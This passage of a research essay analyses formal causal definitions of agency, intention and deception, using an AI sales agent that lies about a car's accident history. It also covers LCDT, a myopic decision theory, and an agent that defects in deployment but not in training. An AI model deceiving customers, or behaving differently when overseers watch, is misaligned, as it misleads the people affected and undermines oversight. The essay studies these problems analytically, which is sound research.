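Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to illustrate the effect of omitting a variable. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines what thermometer the workshop makes, and the thermometer determines whether readings are correct. Three modellers describe this same process with different variables.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
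| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer becomes a decision when the blueprint is omitted because the thermometer's mechanism then represents something else. With the blueprint in the model, the mechanism is how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers, which stays the same if people start to measure temperature on another scale. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is the distribution of thermometers that the whole process produces, which does change with the scale because the designer would draw a different blueprint. In general, if a modeller omits a decision, its direct effects become decisions, and if a modeller omits a utility, its direct causes become utilities. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions of the thermometer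 reasonable and conclude that "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to a choice of variables.

Omitting a utility from the model can change what a deceptive agent appears to want. Suppose the sales agent denies the accident so that the customer believes the car is sound and buys it. If the model includes the customer's belief but not the sale, the belief becomes the utility, and the agent appears to want the customer to hold a false belief as an end in itself.

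Adding an activation to the model has a different result from adding the blueprint, because training can adapt every layer of a network, whereas the workshop's rule stays fixed while the designer adapts. Suppose the modeller includes an activation, the reply and the sale, and customers start to walk away when they hear a denial. If an engineer froze the layers up to the activation and retrained the later ones, the rule leading from the activation to the reply would change. If the engineer instead froze the later layers and retrained the earlier ones, the rule leading from the text to the activation would change. Neither rule would need to change if the reply had no effect on the customer, so the activation and the reply both pass the test, as two decisions of one agent. The test therefore can't settle whether the decision lies in the activation or in the whole answer. It also gives two decisions,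 while the definition of intention by Ward and colleagues allows only one.

Some candidate variables cannot appear in the same model. Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should be logically independent, meaning that no value of one excludes a value of another. The word "not" and the full reply break this rule, because the reply "Yes, it has" excludes "not". A modeller has to choose between them before running any experiment.

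### Merging variables

Merging variables can change how many agents there are and what incentives they have. In actor-critic learning, a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the actor, picks an action, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action would bring. The action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it picked. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that estimate and the actual reward. When the model includes all these variables, the test finds two agents.

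In 2019 Paul Christiano pointed out a problem with a plausible-looking diagram of this system, in which the critic is the only agent. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it would gain from controlling that variable as a means to its utility. This requires a path from the agent's decision through the variable to the utility. In the diagram with only the critic, neither the state nor the reward lies on such a path, so the system appears to have no incentive to influence the state, although in practice it does so to get reward. Kenton and colleagues call this diagram a modelling mistake because it does not treat the actor's choice as a decision. They accept as accurate a coarser diagram with fewer variables and one agent, in which the incentive appears. Ward and colleagues prove that intention needs the same kind of path, so moving from the mistaken diagram to the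 coarser one also changes what the system can intend.

The correct diagram with two agents doesn't settle the matter either, because instrumental control incentives are defined only for single agents. Kenton and colleagues say that a version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of actor and critic. A dealer could build a similar arrangement from two language models, one that predicts how likely each draft reply is to lead to a sale and one that sends the draft with the highest prediction. The first model aims at accuracy and the second at a high prediction, so the sale appears as an aim only if the modeller treats the pair as one agent.

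An ordinary diagram can also hide an incentive because it leaves out the mechanisms. Everitt and colleagues proposed that a system recommending posts should earn utility for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. In their diagram, no path leads from the user's changed opinions to the utility, which suggests that the system has no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers usually fit such a user model to past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the fitted model would predict different clicks, and the system would learn to recommend different posts. They conclude that the paths in a diagram reliably show incentives only if no arrows point to any mechanism except a decision's. The same problem would arise for a sales agent whose training reward comes from a model of customer satisfaction fitted to old conversations.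 Earlier customers' beliefs helped to shape that reward, even though the live customer's belief has no effect on it.

Sometimes the action an agent chooses is not the action that takes place. For a system whose choices a human can override, Kenton and colleagues use separate variables for the choice and for what happens. The agent sees the current state when it chooses but doesn't see whether the human will step in. Its decision rule still depends on how the override works, because ignoring that when learning what to do would be a mistake. An earlier diagram of this system had an arrow from the override into the agent's policy, which could suggest that the agent sees the override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues avoid this confusion by drawing the arrow between mechanisms.

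Many companies put a filter between a model and its customers, which raises the same issue. Suppose the sales agent drafts "Yes, it was in a collision" and the dealer's filter replaces this with "Our cars are in excellent condition". If the modeller records only the message the customer receives, the draft is an omitted variable and the sent message becomes the decision, so the modeller would attribute the filter's evasion to the language model.

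Kenton and colleagues also show how to merge repeated rounds. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward after each pick. Its rule for picking in the second round depends on its first pick and reward. To simplify the diagram, they omit the first pick and reward, so the first round's reward mechanism acts directly on the second round's rule. They then merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. Changing the merged reward mechanism means changing it in both rounds, and observing the merged rule means observing the second-round rule. The resulting diagram has one decision and one utility, and a single arrow between mechanisms represents the whole learning history.

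### What makes a variable a mechanism

This merging procedure bears on an objection that Ryan Carey raised in a comment on the summary by Kenton and colleagues. The test works well once someone has divided the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables, but nothing in a physical system marks that division. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of saving its queen, and he doubted that such questions have right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on the division but replied that repeated rounds provide a natural one, because whatever carries over between rounds belongs to the mechanisms.

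*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the objection by describing the mouse once with mechanism variables and once without. The test finds an agent only in the first description, although the causal model is essentially the same. This is a harder case than the merging Kenton had in mind, because here even the presence of an agent depends on the description.

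Their alternative needs no mechanism variables. It measures how much better one can predict a variable by assuming that it optimises some utility than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the best such prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 and a random guess has −0.69. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. Agency is then a matter of degree, and one can measure it from a system's ordinary behaviour without changing its environment.

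The choice of variables also affects MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, as they acknowledge. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, since one can always invent a utility that rewards exactly those actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. A sales agent that always denies accidents is perfectly predictable as a system that wants to output denials, but we can't infer from this whether it wants to sell cars. However, they prove that one kind of omission is harmless. If the reply affects the sale only through the customer's belief, so that the reply and the sale are independent given the belief, then the score for the belief is at least as high as the score for the sale. A modeller who leaves out the sale but keeps the belief will therefore not miss the goal-directedness.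 As with the thermometer, though, the modeller can't tell whether the agent wanted the belief or something the belief leads to.

### Networks with frozen weights

Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to explain why a trained policy fails their test for agency while its training process passes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

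A language model with frozen weights is like the thermostat. If customers started looking up every car's history and leaving when a dealer had lied, the sales agent would still deny accidents, because its weights would be the same and so would its rule for turning text into replies. Retraining the network on these customers would change the rule. The decision to deny accidents therefore belongs to the network together with its training process.

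Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. In the discussion mentioned above, Everitt said that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution and a thermostat from its designers. He contrasted them with "proper agents" such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, though he called these ideas half-developed. A reader of Kenton and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that most people take agents to be physical systems, and would find it strange to count a system together with its creation process. Counting them together is especially strange for deception, since training included neither this customer nor this car's record, and any intention the training process had would concern customers like the ones in the training data.

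Ward and colleagues count the deployed model as the agent because it adapts to its prompt. Others distinguish the network from the system around it. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, a 2025 survey, describes traditional language models as static after training and the agents built on them as able to learn from interaction. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with a frozen model in which the gain came from an added memory update, although the model's activations already contained information about how its environment worked.

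The bandit algorithm helps explain why both sides have a case. It is a fixed program, and only its memory of past rewards changes between rounds. It passes the test because the modeller counts that memory as part of the mechanism. Now suppose a language model with frozen weights has dealt with four customers in one long context, and all four left when they heard a denial. The modeller can describe this same network in two ways. If the four outcomes are treated as observations, the language model applies one fixed rule to a longer text, and no mechanism has changed. If the customers are merged into one repeated round, the rule for a typical customer changes when customers' reactions change, and the language model is an agent.

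This kind of adaptation lasts only for the current context, because the next conversation starts from the same weights. It also covers only consequences that the text describes or contains. So a deployed model can pass the test for a reply within a conversation, provided it would change that reply if the context showed that the results would be different. But the general rule it follows across all conversations comes from training, so by this test that rule is a decision of the training process.

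### The record or the feature as the observation

The choice of observation variable affects how many false statements count as deliberate. Suppose a sales agent denies an accident in each of 100 conversations about cars whose records list one. Suppose also that an internal feature of the network, a pattern in its activations, encodes whether the record lists an accident, but has the value "no accident" in 20 of the conversations.

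A simple rule would be that the agent believes whatever its observation variable shows. If that variable is the record, the agent knew about the accident every time, and all 100 denials were knowing falsehoods. If it is the feature, 80 were knowing falsehoods and the other 20 were honest mistakes, even though the replies and the cars are the same.

The difference comes from leaving out a variable. On the definition Friedl and colleagues use, an agent observes the direct parents of its decision, which here is the reply. If the model has a record that determines a feature, and the feature determines the reply, then only the feature is a parent. The agent observes the feature, and the record is latent. If the modeller omits the feature, the record becomes the parent, so the agent observes the record instead. The 20 misreadings become randomness in how the agent responds to what it observed.

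The simple rule drops part of the behavioural account of belief that Sahbane and colleagues use, namely that the agent's behaviour must respond to what it observes. An agent that denies every accident has no belief about the accident on that account, so all 100 denials meet the condition that the sender does not believe the false statement, whichever variable is the observation. (They must still meet the conditions on intention and on the customer's belief.)

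The two counts differ again if the decision also includes the internal form that the agent fills in, and the form always matches the feature. For the 20 misread conversations, the modeller has to ask what the agent would have written if it had observed proof of an accident. If the proof arrives as text and the network misreads it as it misread the record, the form stays the same, and the agent still has no belief about whether the car was sound. If the modeller instead supplies the proof by setting the feature to "accident", the form changes, so the agent did believe that the car was sound.

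| Account of belief | Denials the agent does not believe, with the record as observation | With the feature as observation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes what its observation shows | 100 | 80 |
| Behavioural account, decision is the reply | 100 | 100 |
| Behavioural account, decision is the reply and the form | 100 | 80 |

Using the feature as the observation also requires experiments on activations to find such a feature and show that the network relies on it. Even then, the 20 misreadings may not be mistakes, because Kenton and colleagues' test applies to the feature as well as to the reply. Suppose the misreadings disappear when an engineer retrains the network on customers who leave when they hear a denial. The feature's mechanism then responds to what lies downstream of it. If that response also stops once the feature has no effects, the feature is itself a decision. Training may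 have produced a rule that misreads some records because the misreadings sold cars. If the misreadings persist after retraining, perhaps because those 20 records use an unusual layout, they are more reasonably counted as mistakes.

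## One decision per token or one per episode

To apply Ward and colleagues' definition of intention to a reply, a modeller has to treat either one token or the whole reply or episode as the decision. Game theorists have faced a similar choice since the 1950s, because a player in a game usually moves more than once. They can treat the player as picking a complete plan before the game starts, or treat each point at which the player moves as belonging to a separate player.

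A small version of the car sale lets us compare the two views. The sales agent answers the customer's question in two words, each either *a* or *b*. The answer *aa* means "no accident", *bb* means "accident", and *ab* and *ba* are nonsense. The customer buys only if she hears *aa*. The agent's utility is 10 for the lie *aa*, which makes the sale, 0 for the honest answer *bb*, and −4 for nonsense.

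### A separate player for every move

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, credit the mathematician Harold Kuhn with defining the "agent form" of a game in 1953. It replaces each player with a group of agents, one for each situation in which the player might have to move, and all of them receive the original player's payoff. The economist Reinhard Selten made this form central to the study of rational play in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). He considered the usual table of complete plans inadequate because it does not show what a plan prescribes in situations that never arise if everyone follows it.

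In the two-word game, one player picks the first word, and another sees it and picks the second. Neither can improve on *aa* or *bb* by changing only its own word, since that produces nonsense. For example, if the second player always says *b*, a first player who switches to *a* gets −4 instead of the 0 for *bb*. Checking single changes along the path of actual play therefore doesn't distinguish the best answer from a worse one.

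The check works if it also covers situations that play never reaches. After an opening *a*, the second player gets 10 for *a* and −4 for *b*, so always saying *b* is a mistake there, even though it has no effect when the first player opens with *b*. Once the second player's rule is corrected, the first player does better by opening with *a*, and *bb* no longer passes the check.

This is an instance of the one-step deviation principle. A plan is optimal if there is no situation, reached or unreached, in which the player would gain by changing only the action it takes there. The principle holds under perfect recall, meaning that the player never forgets what it has observed or done. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) shows how it can fail otherwise. In one example, a decision maker moves twice and has forgotten the first move by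 the time of the second. An inferior pair of moves then passes the test, because improving on it requires changing both moves at once. The same happens in the two-word game if the second player can't see the first word. The second player then has only one situation to consider, so there is no unreached situation in which it would gain by changing its action, and *bb* passes the test.

A language model that rereads the whole text before each token has perfect recall, since the text contains everything it has been told and has written. For such a model, the same plans are best under the token view and the whole-plan view. The best plans can differ if the program running the model deletes part of the text along the way, such as the private reasoning behind one reply before the model writes the next.

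Piccione and Rubinstein also describe an interpretation of such games that fits language models quite well. In 1957, the mathematician J. R. Isbell proposed that a single "player" might be an organisation whose staff share the same interests but act at different times, each following instructions. A network's weights are like one set of instructions for every position in the text, and the computation at each position is like a member of staff who reads the text so far and adds a token.

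### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver leaves a bar at night and heads home on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he takes neither he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

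In the bar he can only settle on one rule for both exits. If he drives on with probability *x* at each, the plan is worth

$$4x(1-x) + x^2 = 4x - 3x^2,$$

which is largest at *x* = 2/3. So the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, and it is worth 4/3.

Suppose he then reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit but reaches the second only two times in three, so he puts probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 on being at the first. If he now picks a new value of *x* for this exit and any later one, he expects

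$$0.6\,(4x - 3x^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3x),$$

and this is largest at *x* = 1/3. He now wants to exit with probability 2/3, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect in the bar and his preferences haven't changed. The only rule that he would not want to revise at an exit is to leave with probability 5/9, which is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, when judged from the bar.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations differ between planning and acting but deny any inconsistency. As Lambert and colleagues summarise their argument, a driver at an exit controls only what he does there and has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to leave at the other exit with probability 1/3, then leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 0.6 × (4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so he has no reason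 to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

Piccione and Rubinstein discuss the same resolution and prove that an optimal plan always passes this kind of check, but they don't regard the resolution as the only reasonable one. A driver might equally suppose that whatever he decides now, he will decide again at the next exit, since he will be the same person with the same information. They find both assumptions intuitive and neither universally valid. Some plans that aren't optimal also pass the check, such as the honest answer *bb* when the second word is chosen without access to the first.

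The two views differ on how much control a decision maker has over its later actions. Lambert and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the decision maker controls only its present action and merely predicts the rest, and at the other it commits to a full plan. In between, it might be able to reconsider at some points and not at others. A language model's architecture ensures only that the same weights will process whatever text comes next, which doesn't determine where the model falls on this range.

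### An agent that ignores its effect on later decisions

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an essay on an AI safety forum, takes the limited-control view much further, in the hope of preventing deception. It starts from causal decision theory, which tells an agent to pick the action whose effects it expects to be best. An agent that follows the modified theory, called Lonely CDT, first edits its causal model by cutting the last link on every path from its own decision to another decision. It replaces each cut link with its prior, a fixed probability distribution over what the agent making that other decision will do. It therefore acts as though nothing it does affects other agents' decisions or its own later ones.

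The driver in Aumann, Hart and Perry's account also takes his other decision as given. But the two exits look identical to him, whereas an LCDT agent ignores its influence even on a later decision that directly observes its present action.

"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" argues that deception needs a plan that runs through somebody else's decision. Its example adapts the driver example. An agent passes through *N* training situations with an overseer and then *M* deployment situations without one, and it can't tell which kind it is in. If it defects in training, it earns 1 and the episode ends. If it cooperates, it moves on and forgets where it was. Defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating all the way to the end earns nothing. An ordinary planner has a reason to cooperate often enough to get through training. An LCDT agent assumes that its action doesn't affect the overseer, so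 it sees no benefit in cooperating during training. Because it still gains from defecting in deployment, it always defects.

The essay treats that outcome as desirable because overseers then see the defection during training and can correct it. It claims only that an LCDT agent would have no reason to behave better under observation than elsewhere, not that the agent would be well behaved. The essay mistakenly gives the ordinary planner's probability of defecting as 1/3 when *N* and *M* are both 1, which is the answer for Piccione and Rubinstein's payoffs. With the essay's payoffs, a planner that cooperates with probability *x* earns (1 − *x*) + 4*x*(1 − *x*) = 1 + 3*x* − 4*x*², so its best plan is to defect with probability 5/8. The essay's argument requires only that this probability be less than 1.

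Under the formal definitions, the edit rules out deception, at least in the agent's own model, because it leaves no path from the agent's decision to the receiver's.

The two-word answer shows how much this depends on the unit of decision. The LCDT sales agent assigns the customer's purchase a fixed probability, whatever it tells her, because the purchase is another agent's decision. It therefore expects to influence only the penalty for nonsense. If its decision is the whole answer, *aa* and *bb* are equally good and it has no reason to lie. If each word is a decision, the agent has to guess its second word when it chooses the first. Suppose its prior gives *a* probability *m* as the second word. Opening with *a* then carries an expected penalty of 4(1 − *m*) and opening with *b* a penalty of 4*m*, so the agent opens with *a* whenever *m* is above one half. It then sees the *a* and repeats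 it to avoid talking nonsense. The agent tells the customer that the car was never in an accident because it expected its second word to be *a*.

The essay states that the prior makes no difference in its own problems and gives the conditions under which it would. The agent must be able to influence some later variable without going through another agent, and one of the decisions it has cut off must also influence that variable. Readability meets both conditions when each word is a separate decision. By the formal definition, the agent has deceived nobody because it did not intend to affect the purchase, but the customer is as misled as before.

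Readers of the essay raised other objections, and the authors accepted several of them:

- The agent has to know which variables are decisions. If its model describes the customer as a mechanism that buys when it hears *aa*, with no agent inside, nothing is cut and the agent lies to her for the 10. The authors acknowledge this problem.
- An agent that can't influence decisions can still interfere with what they do. One commenter imagined an agent that swaps the wiring of two buttons before someone else presses one. A sales agent would see no point in talking the customer out of an inspection, but it could see a point in making the "book an inspection" button do nothing. One of the authors answered that it would not bother to hide this.
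- The edited model can be incoherent. If the agent burns somebody's kite, its model may say that the kite is gone and also that the owner is probably still flying it. The authors reply that the agent uses the edited model only at the moment of decision and learns from an accurate one.
- The agent loses useful abilities. It can't see the point of asking a human to open a door, so the authors expect LCDT to be useful mainly for agents that imitate others.

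In the same discussion, one of the authors conceded that deciding how to split one decision into smaller ones is a problem for every theory based on causal decision theory. The problem also affects a variant they considered and rejected, in which the agent cuts a link only after the link has passed through *N* other decisions. An *N* of 20 would cover about one sentence ahead if each decision is a token, and a long conversation if each decision is an answer.

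### Five models of the same lie

By the one-step deviation principle, the same plans are optimal whether each token or the whole plan counts as one decision. The intentions may still differ, because the unit of decision limits the alternatives that the definition compares with the agent's choice.

In each of the five models below, the agent outputs *aa* and gets 10. The modeller then guarantees the sale and looks for an alternative worth at least 10.

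| Case | Decision | What happens to the rest of the answer | Best alternative | Its value | Sale intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole answer | The agent chooses both words together | *bb* | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | The first word | The second word stays *a* | *ba* | 10 − 4 = 6 | No |
| 3 | The first word | The second word copies the first | *bb* | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | The first word, with "nonsense or not" as an extra variable | The second word stays *a* | *ba*, with readability guaranteed too | 10 | Yes, together with readability |
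| 5 | An activation that sets both words | The activation sets both words | *bb* | 10 | Yes |

The agent, the customer and the words are the same in every row. The change between cases 1 and 2 comes from the reference set. The honest answer differs from the lie in both words, so an agent that can change only one of them can't reach it. The only other option is worse for a reason unrelated to honesty. Even a penalty of 0.01 would leave that option short of 10, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

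Cases 2 and 3 differ in what the second word would have been if the first had been *b*. Selten was concerned with unreached situations of this kind. With the sale guaranteed, a rational second player follows *b* with *b*, since *bb* is worth 10 and *ba* only 6. Case 3 describes such a player, and its verdict agrees with the whole-answer view. Case 2 describes a player that would follow *b* with *a*, which makes the reply worth less.

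Real language models fall between these two cases because they sample their words. Let *p* be the probability that the second word is *a* after an opening *a*, and *q* the probability that it is *b* after an opening *b*. The opening *a* is then worth 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*). If the modeller guarantees a sale in exactly the runs where the opening *a* would have produced one, the opening *b* is worth 10*p* − 4(1 − *q*), which is at least as good as the opening *a* exactly when *q* ≥ *p*. With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.95, the values are 9.86 for *a* and 9.70 for *b*, so the first word doesn't count as intended to make the sale. If *q* rises to 0.99, it does. The verdict therefore depends on whether the model finishes an honest answer as reliably as a dishonest one, which seems a poor guide to its reasons for lying. Researchers can at least measure this reliability by forcing the opening and sampling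 what follows, as the resampling experiments do.

In case 4 the first word still can't reach *bb*, but the modeller has added a variable for readability, and guaranteeing readability removes the penalty that spoiled the comparison. Neither guarantee is enough alone, because guaranteeing only the sale leaves *ba* worth 6, and guaranteeing only readability leaves it worth 0, since the customer doesn't buy. Guaranteeing both makes *ba* worth 10, so the two form a smallest set and the agent intends both.

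A modeller can get the same result by accident, because the definition also allows utility variables in the set. If the modeller writes the agent's utility as two variables, 10 for the sale and −4 for nonsense, then guaranteeing the sale and a zero penalty gives 10, and the sale is intended. If the modeller writes it as one total, guaranteeing that total is enough, so a set that also contains the sale isn't minimal. The verdict then stays at "not intended", though few people would expect the agent's intentions to depend on how its utility is written.

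Case 5 agrees with case 1 because the activation can lead to all of *bb*. This assumes that the reference set contains an activation value that leads to *bb*, which a researcher could take from a run in which the agent admitted the accident. If changing the activation altered only the first word, and the second word followed from the text, the calculation would become case 2 or case 3.

The models also differ on whether the agent intends its words. In case 5 both words come after the decision. If the modeller guarantees both, the customer hears *aa* and buys whatever the activation was, so the agent intends its words as a means to the sale. In case 3 only the second word comes after the decision. Guaranteeing that it is *a* doesn't help an agent that opened with *b*, because the reply is then *ba*. Guaranteeing the sale is sufficient without guaranteeing the second word, so no smallest set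 contains that word and the agent doesn't intend it, even though the sale depends on it. The definition does count the coffee robot's intermediate steps as intended, because the robot can skip any step that is already guaranteed. It fails to count the second word because the two words are useful only together.

If the second word is the decision, its observation is the opening *a* and its only alternative is *ab*, which is worth 6 with the sale guaranteed. So under case 3's rule of copying, the first word counts as intending the sale and the second only completes it. If each word is instead judged with the other held fixed, neither counts as intending the sale, although the whole answer does.

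### Commitment as a reason to choose the whole episode

One reply to these difficulties is that the right unit of decision is the policy for the whole episode because, as Ward and colleagues point out, a policy commits the agent to its later actions. The modeller also doesn't have to hold anything outside the decision fixed, so the difference between cases 2 and 3 can't arise.

This advantage is bigger than the two-word example suggests. Suppose the customer asks about accidents and then about repairs, buys only if the agent denies both, and complains if the two answers don't fit together. If a complaint lowers the agent's payoff by 4, this is the same game with answers in place of words. Taking the first answer as the decision, with the second held at a denial, gives 6 and the verdict of case 2. So a modeller who treats whole answers as decisions to avoid the problem with tokens runs into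 the same problem as soon as the conversation has two turns, while one who uses a policy for the whole episode avoids it at any length.

However, commitment justifies the choice less well than it first appears to. An agent might commit itself to a particular word, as in case 2, and say *a* second whatever came first, or it might commit itself to a rule such as copying, as in case 3. Measured at the first word, only the case 2 agent fails to count as intending the sale, even though it would finish its denial after any opening. An episode-wide policy gives the expected verdict for both agents because the alternative policy can change both words, not because the agents are committed to anything.

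Modeling an agent as if it picked a policy doesn't show that it committed to one. Piccione and Rubinstein argue more generally that a decision maker who knows it can revise a plan later would be naive to count on following it. Frozen weights do fix how a language model responds to every possible text, which is a commitment of a sort, but it comes from training rather than from a choice the model makes in the conversation.

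A policy is also too coarse a unit for locating a deception within an episode. The definition can give different verdicts in different settings, so an agent with one policy may intend a sale with one customer and not with another. But within a single conversation, the definition applies only to the policy as a whole. If the agent answers honestly, then lies, then retracts the lie, all three acts belong to one decision, and such retractions need separate treatment.

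### Emission as a reason to choose tokens

The opposite view is that a language model outputs only tokens, so any larger decision is the modeller's invention. The one-step deviation principle partly supports this view. Under perfect recall, a modeller who considers changing one token at a time, assuming the later tokens are chosen well in response, misses no improvement that changing the whole plan could bring.

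The network itself outputs only probabilities, from which the sampler draws a token. In game theory, a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in each situation is called a behavioural strategy. So if the unit of decision had to be whatever the network outputs, it would be a distribution over tokens, and the word "not" in a particular reply would be partly the result of a random number. By the same argument, a person's decisions would be single syllables.

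Treating each token as a decision also makes it hard to choose a sensible reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of the definition compares the agent's choice with the best alternative in the set. If "never" would have sold the car as well as "not" did, that alternative is already as good without guaranteeing any outcome, so the agent counts as intending nothing. The same happens with whole answers when two wordings mean the same thing, but the modeller can group those answers by meaning, as Pona and colleagues do. A single token often has no meaning to group by until the rest of the sentence is written.

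We can repair this by making readability a variable every time, as in case 4. The agent then chooses "not" with the intention of selling the car, but it also chooses other words with that intention. If the customer would walk away from a garbled reply, then replacing "the" with "of" would lose the sale as surely as an admission would. Guaranteeing both the sale and readability would make the swap harmless, but guaranteeing only one would not. So by the definition, the agent chose "the" with the intention of selling the car.

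## False statements that are later corrected

In the versions of the car sale so far, the agent never corrected its false answer. If it does correct the answer a few messages later, whether it deceived the customer depends on which of her decisions the modeller includes, as well as on where the modeller places the agent's own decision.

Suppose the conversation has four steps. The agent denies or admits the accident, and the customer stays in the chat or leaves. If she stays after a denial, the agent corrects itself or says nothing more about the accident, and she then buys the car or doesn't.

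### A lie with a planned correction

Agent P earns 1 if the customer stays, perhaps because the dealer wants her phone number. It loses 5 if the dealer sells her the car without disclosing the accident. The customer would leave if she heard about the accident at the start. If she stays, she buys the car unless she learns about the accident.

| What agent P does | What the customer does | P's payoff |
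|---|---|---|
| Admits the accident | Leaves | 0 |
| Denies it and stays silent | Stays and buys | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Denies it and then corrects itself | Stays and doesn't buy | 1 |

P's best policy is to lie and then correct the lie. Suppose the decision is P's whole policy and the alternative is to admit the accident immediately. If the customer had been certain to stay, the alternative would also have been worth 1, so P intended her to stay.

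The other two conditions for deception also hold. When the customer decides to stay, she falsely believes that the car has had no accident, since proof of one would have made her leave. P does not share this belief, because its policy includes a correction that it would not send if the records were clean, so its behavior depends on the accident. P therefore deceived the customer when she decided to stay.

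P benefits from lying only because it can correct the lie later. If P had to let its first answer stand, a denial would be worth −4 and an admission 0, so P would tell the truth. The penalty for an undisclosed sale makes P correct itself, but it doesn't make P's first answer honest. For P to tell the truth from the start, the denial itself would have to carry a penalty of more than 1, whether or not P later corrects it.

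The behavioural version of the definition could miss this deception. Once the customer is certain to stay, lying and then correcting the lie is worth 1 to P, the same as telling the truth at once. An optimal agent could therefore keep lying, and the experimenter would see no change. If sending the extra message reduced P's payoff by 0.1, lying would be worth 0.9 and telling the truth would still be worth 1, so P would switch to the truth and the test would detect the intention.

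If the modeller includes only the customer's decision whether to buy and leaves out her decision to stay, no deception appears, although the conversation is the same. By the time she decides whether to buy, she has read the correction and correctly believes that the car was in an accident. P may still have intended her decision, even though she made it with a true belief. If she had been certain not to buy, staying silent would also have been worth 1, so P corrected itself to prevent the purchase.

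A modeller who treats the correction as the agent's only decision gets the same result. By then the customer has already stayed. P's message is true and replaces a false belief with a true one, so the correction is judged honest. Sahbane and colleagues did not have to choose between an early and a late decision by the receiver, because their games had one time step.

### The same transcript from a mistake

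Agent Q sends exactly the same messages. It misreads the record, denies the accident, then rereads the record and corrects itself. Its customer would have stayed whatever it said. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy it could have followed, so Q can't have intended her to stay. On the behavioural account, she also has no belief about the accident at that point, because proof of an accident would not have changed what she did.

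P and Q differ in two ways. One lied and the other made a mistake, and their customers would have reacted differently to the truth. We can swap the customers to see which difference matters.

If P tells a customer something it knows to be false, but she would have stayed anyway, then P did not intend her to stay and did not deceive her. If P does not know which customers would stay anyway and lies to all of them, it deceives only those who would otherwise have left.

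If Q makes its mistake with a customer who would otherwise have left, she stays because of a false belief. Suppose that Q also earns 1 when a customer stays. It can then count as having intended her to stay, so only the condition about its own belief can clear it of deception. If the decision is the first answer and the observation is Q's reading of the record, Q believed what it wrote, because it would have admitted the accident if it had read the record correctly. But if the decision is the policy for the whole episode, Q's conduct includes the correction. Q would not have sent a correction if the car had a clean history, so its conduct responds to the accident and it does not count as believing that the car was sound. It then meets all three conditions for deception, even though its mistake was honest and it corrected it.

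The mistake could also come from the sampler. Suppose the network reads the record correctly but still gives a denial a probability of 2%, and the sampler draws one. The agent corrects itself in the next message, and it has the same payoffs and customer as P. Ward and colleagues handle randomness by letting the agent observe a private random number, so the denial counts as part of its policy. This policy earns 0.02 on average, while always admitting the accident earns 0. If the customer were guaranteed to stay whenever the random number leads to a denial, the two policies would earn the same, so the agent intended her to stay and counts as having deceived her.

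The behavioural version gives the opposite verdict. Even if the customer were certain to stay, the sampler would still draw a denial 2% of the time. The agent's policy would be unchanged, so on this version it intended nothing. The two versions agree only for optimal agents, and this agent isn't optimal, because with these payoffs an optimal agent would lie every time. For accidental falsehoods that benefit the agent, the behavioural verdict seems better.

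| Agent and customer | What the model includes | Did the agent intend her to stay? | Her belief about the accident when she decides | Deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P; she would leave on hearing the truth | Her decision to stay | Yes | False | Yes |
| P; she would leave | Only her decision to buy | Not in the model | True | No |
| P; she would leave | Only the correction and what follows | Not in the model | True | No |
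| P; she would stay anyway | Her decision to stay | No | None | No |
| Q misreads the record; she would stay anyway | Her decision to stay | No | None | No |
| Q misreads the record; she would leave | Her decision to stay, with Q's first answer as its decision | Yes, if Q is paid for it | False | No |
| Q misreads the record; she would leave | Her decision to stay, with Q's whole policy as its decision | Yes, if Q is paid for it | False | Yes, if Q is paid for it |
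| The sampler slips; she would leave | Her decision to stay | Yes by the utility version, no by the behavioural one | False | Depends on the version |

The transcripts in all eight rows can be identical, even after the correction, so nobody could work out these verdicts by reading the transcripts.

### Silence and retraction

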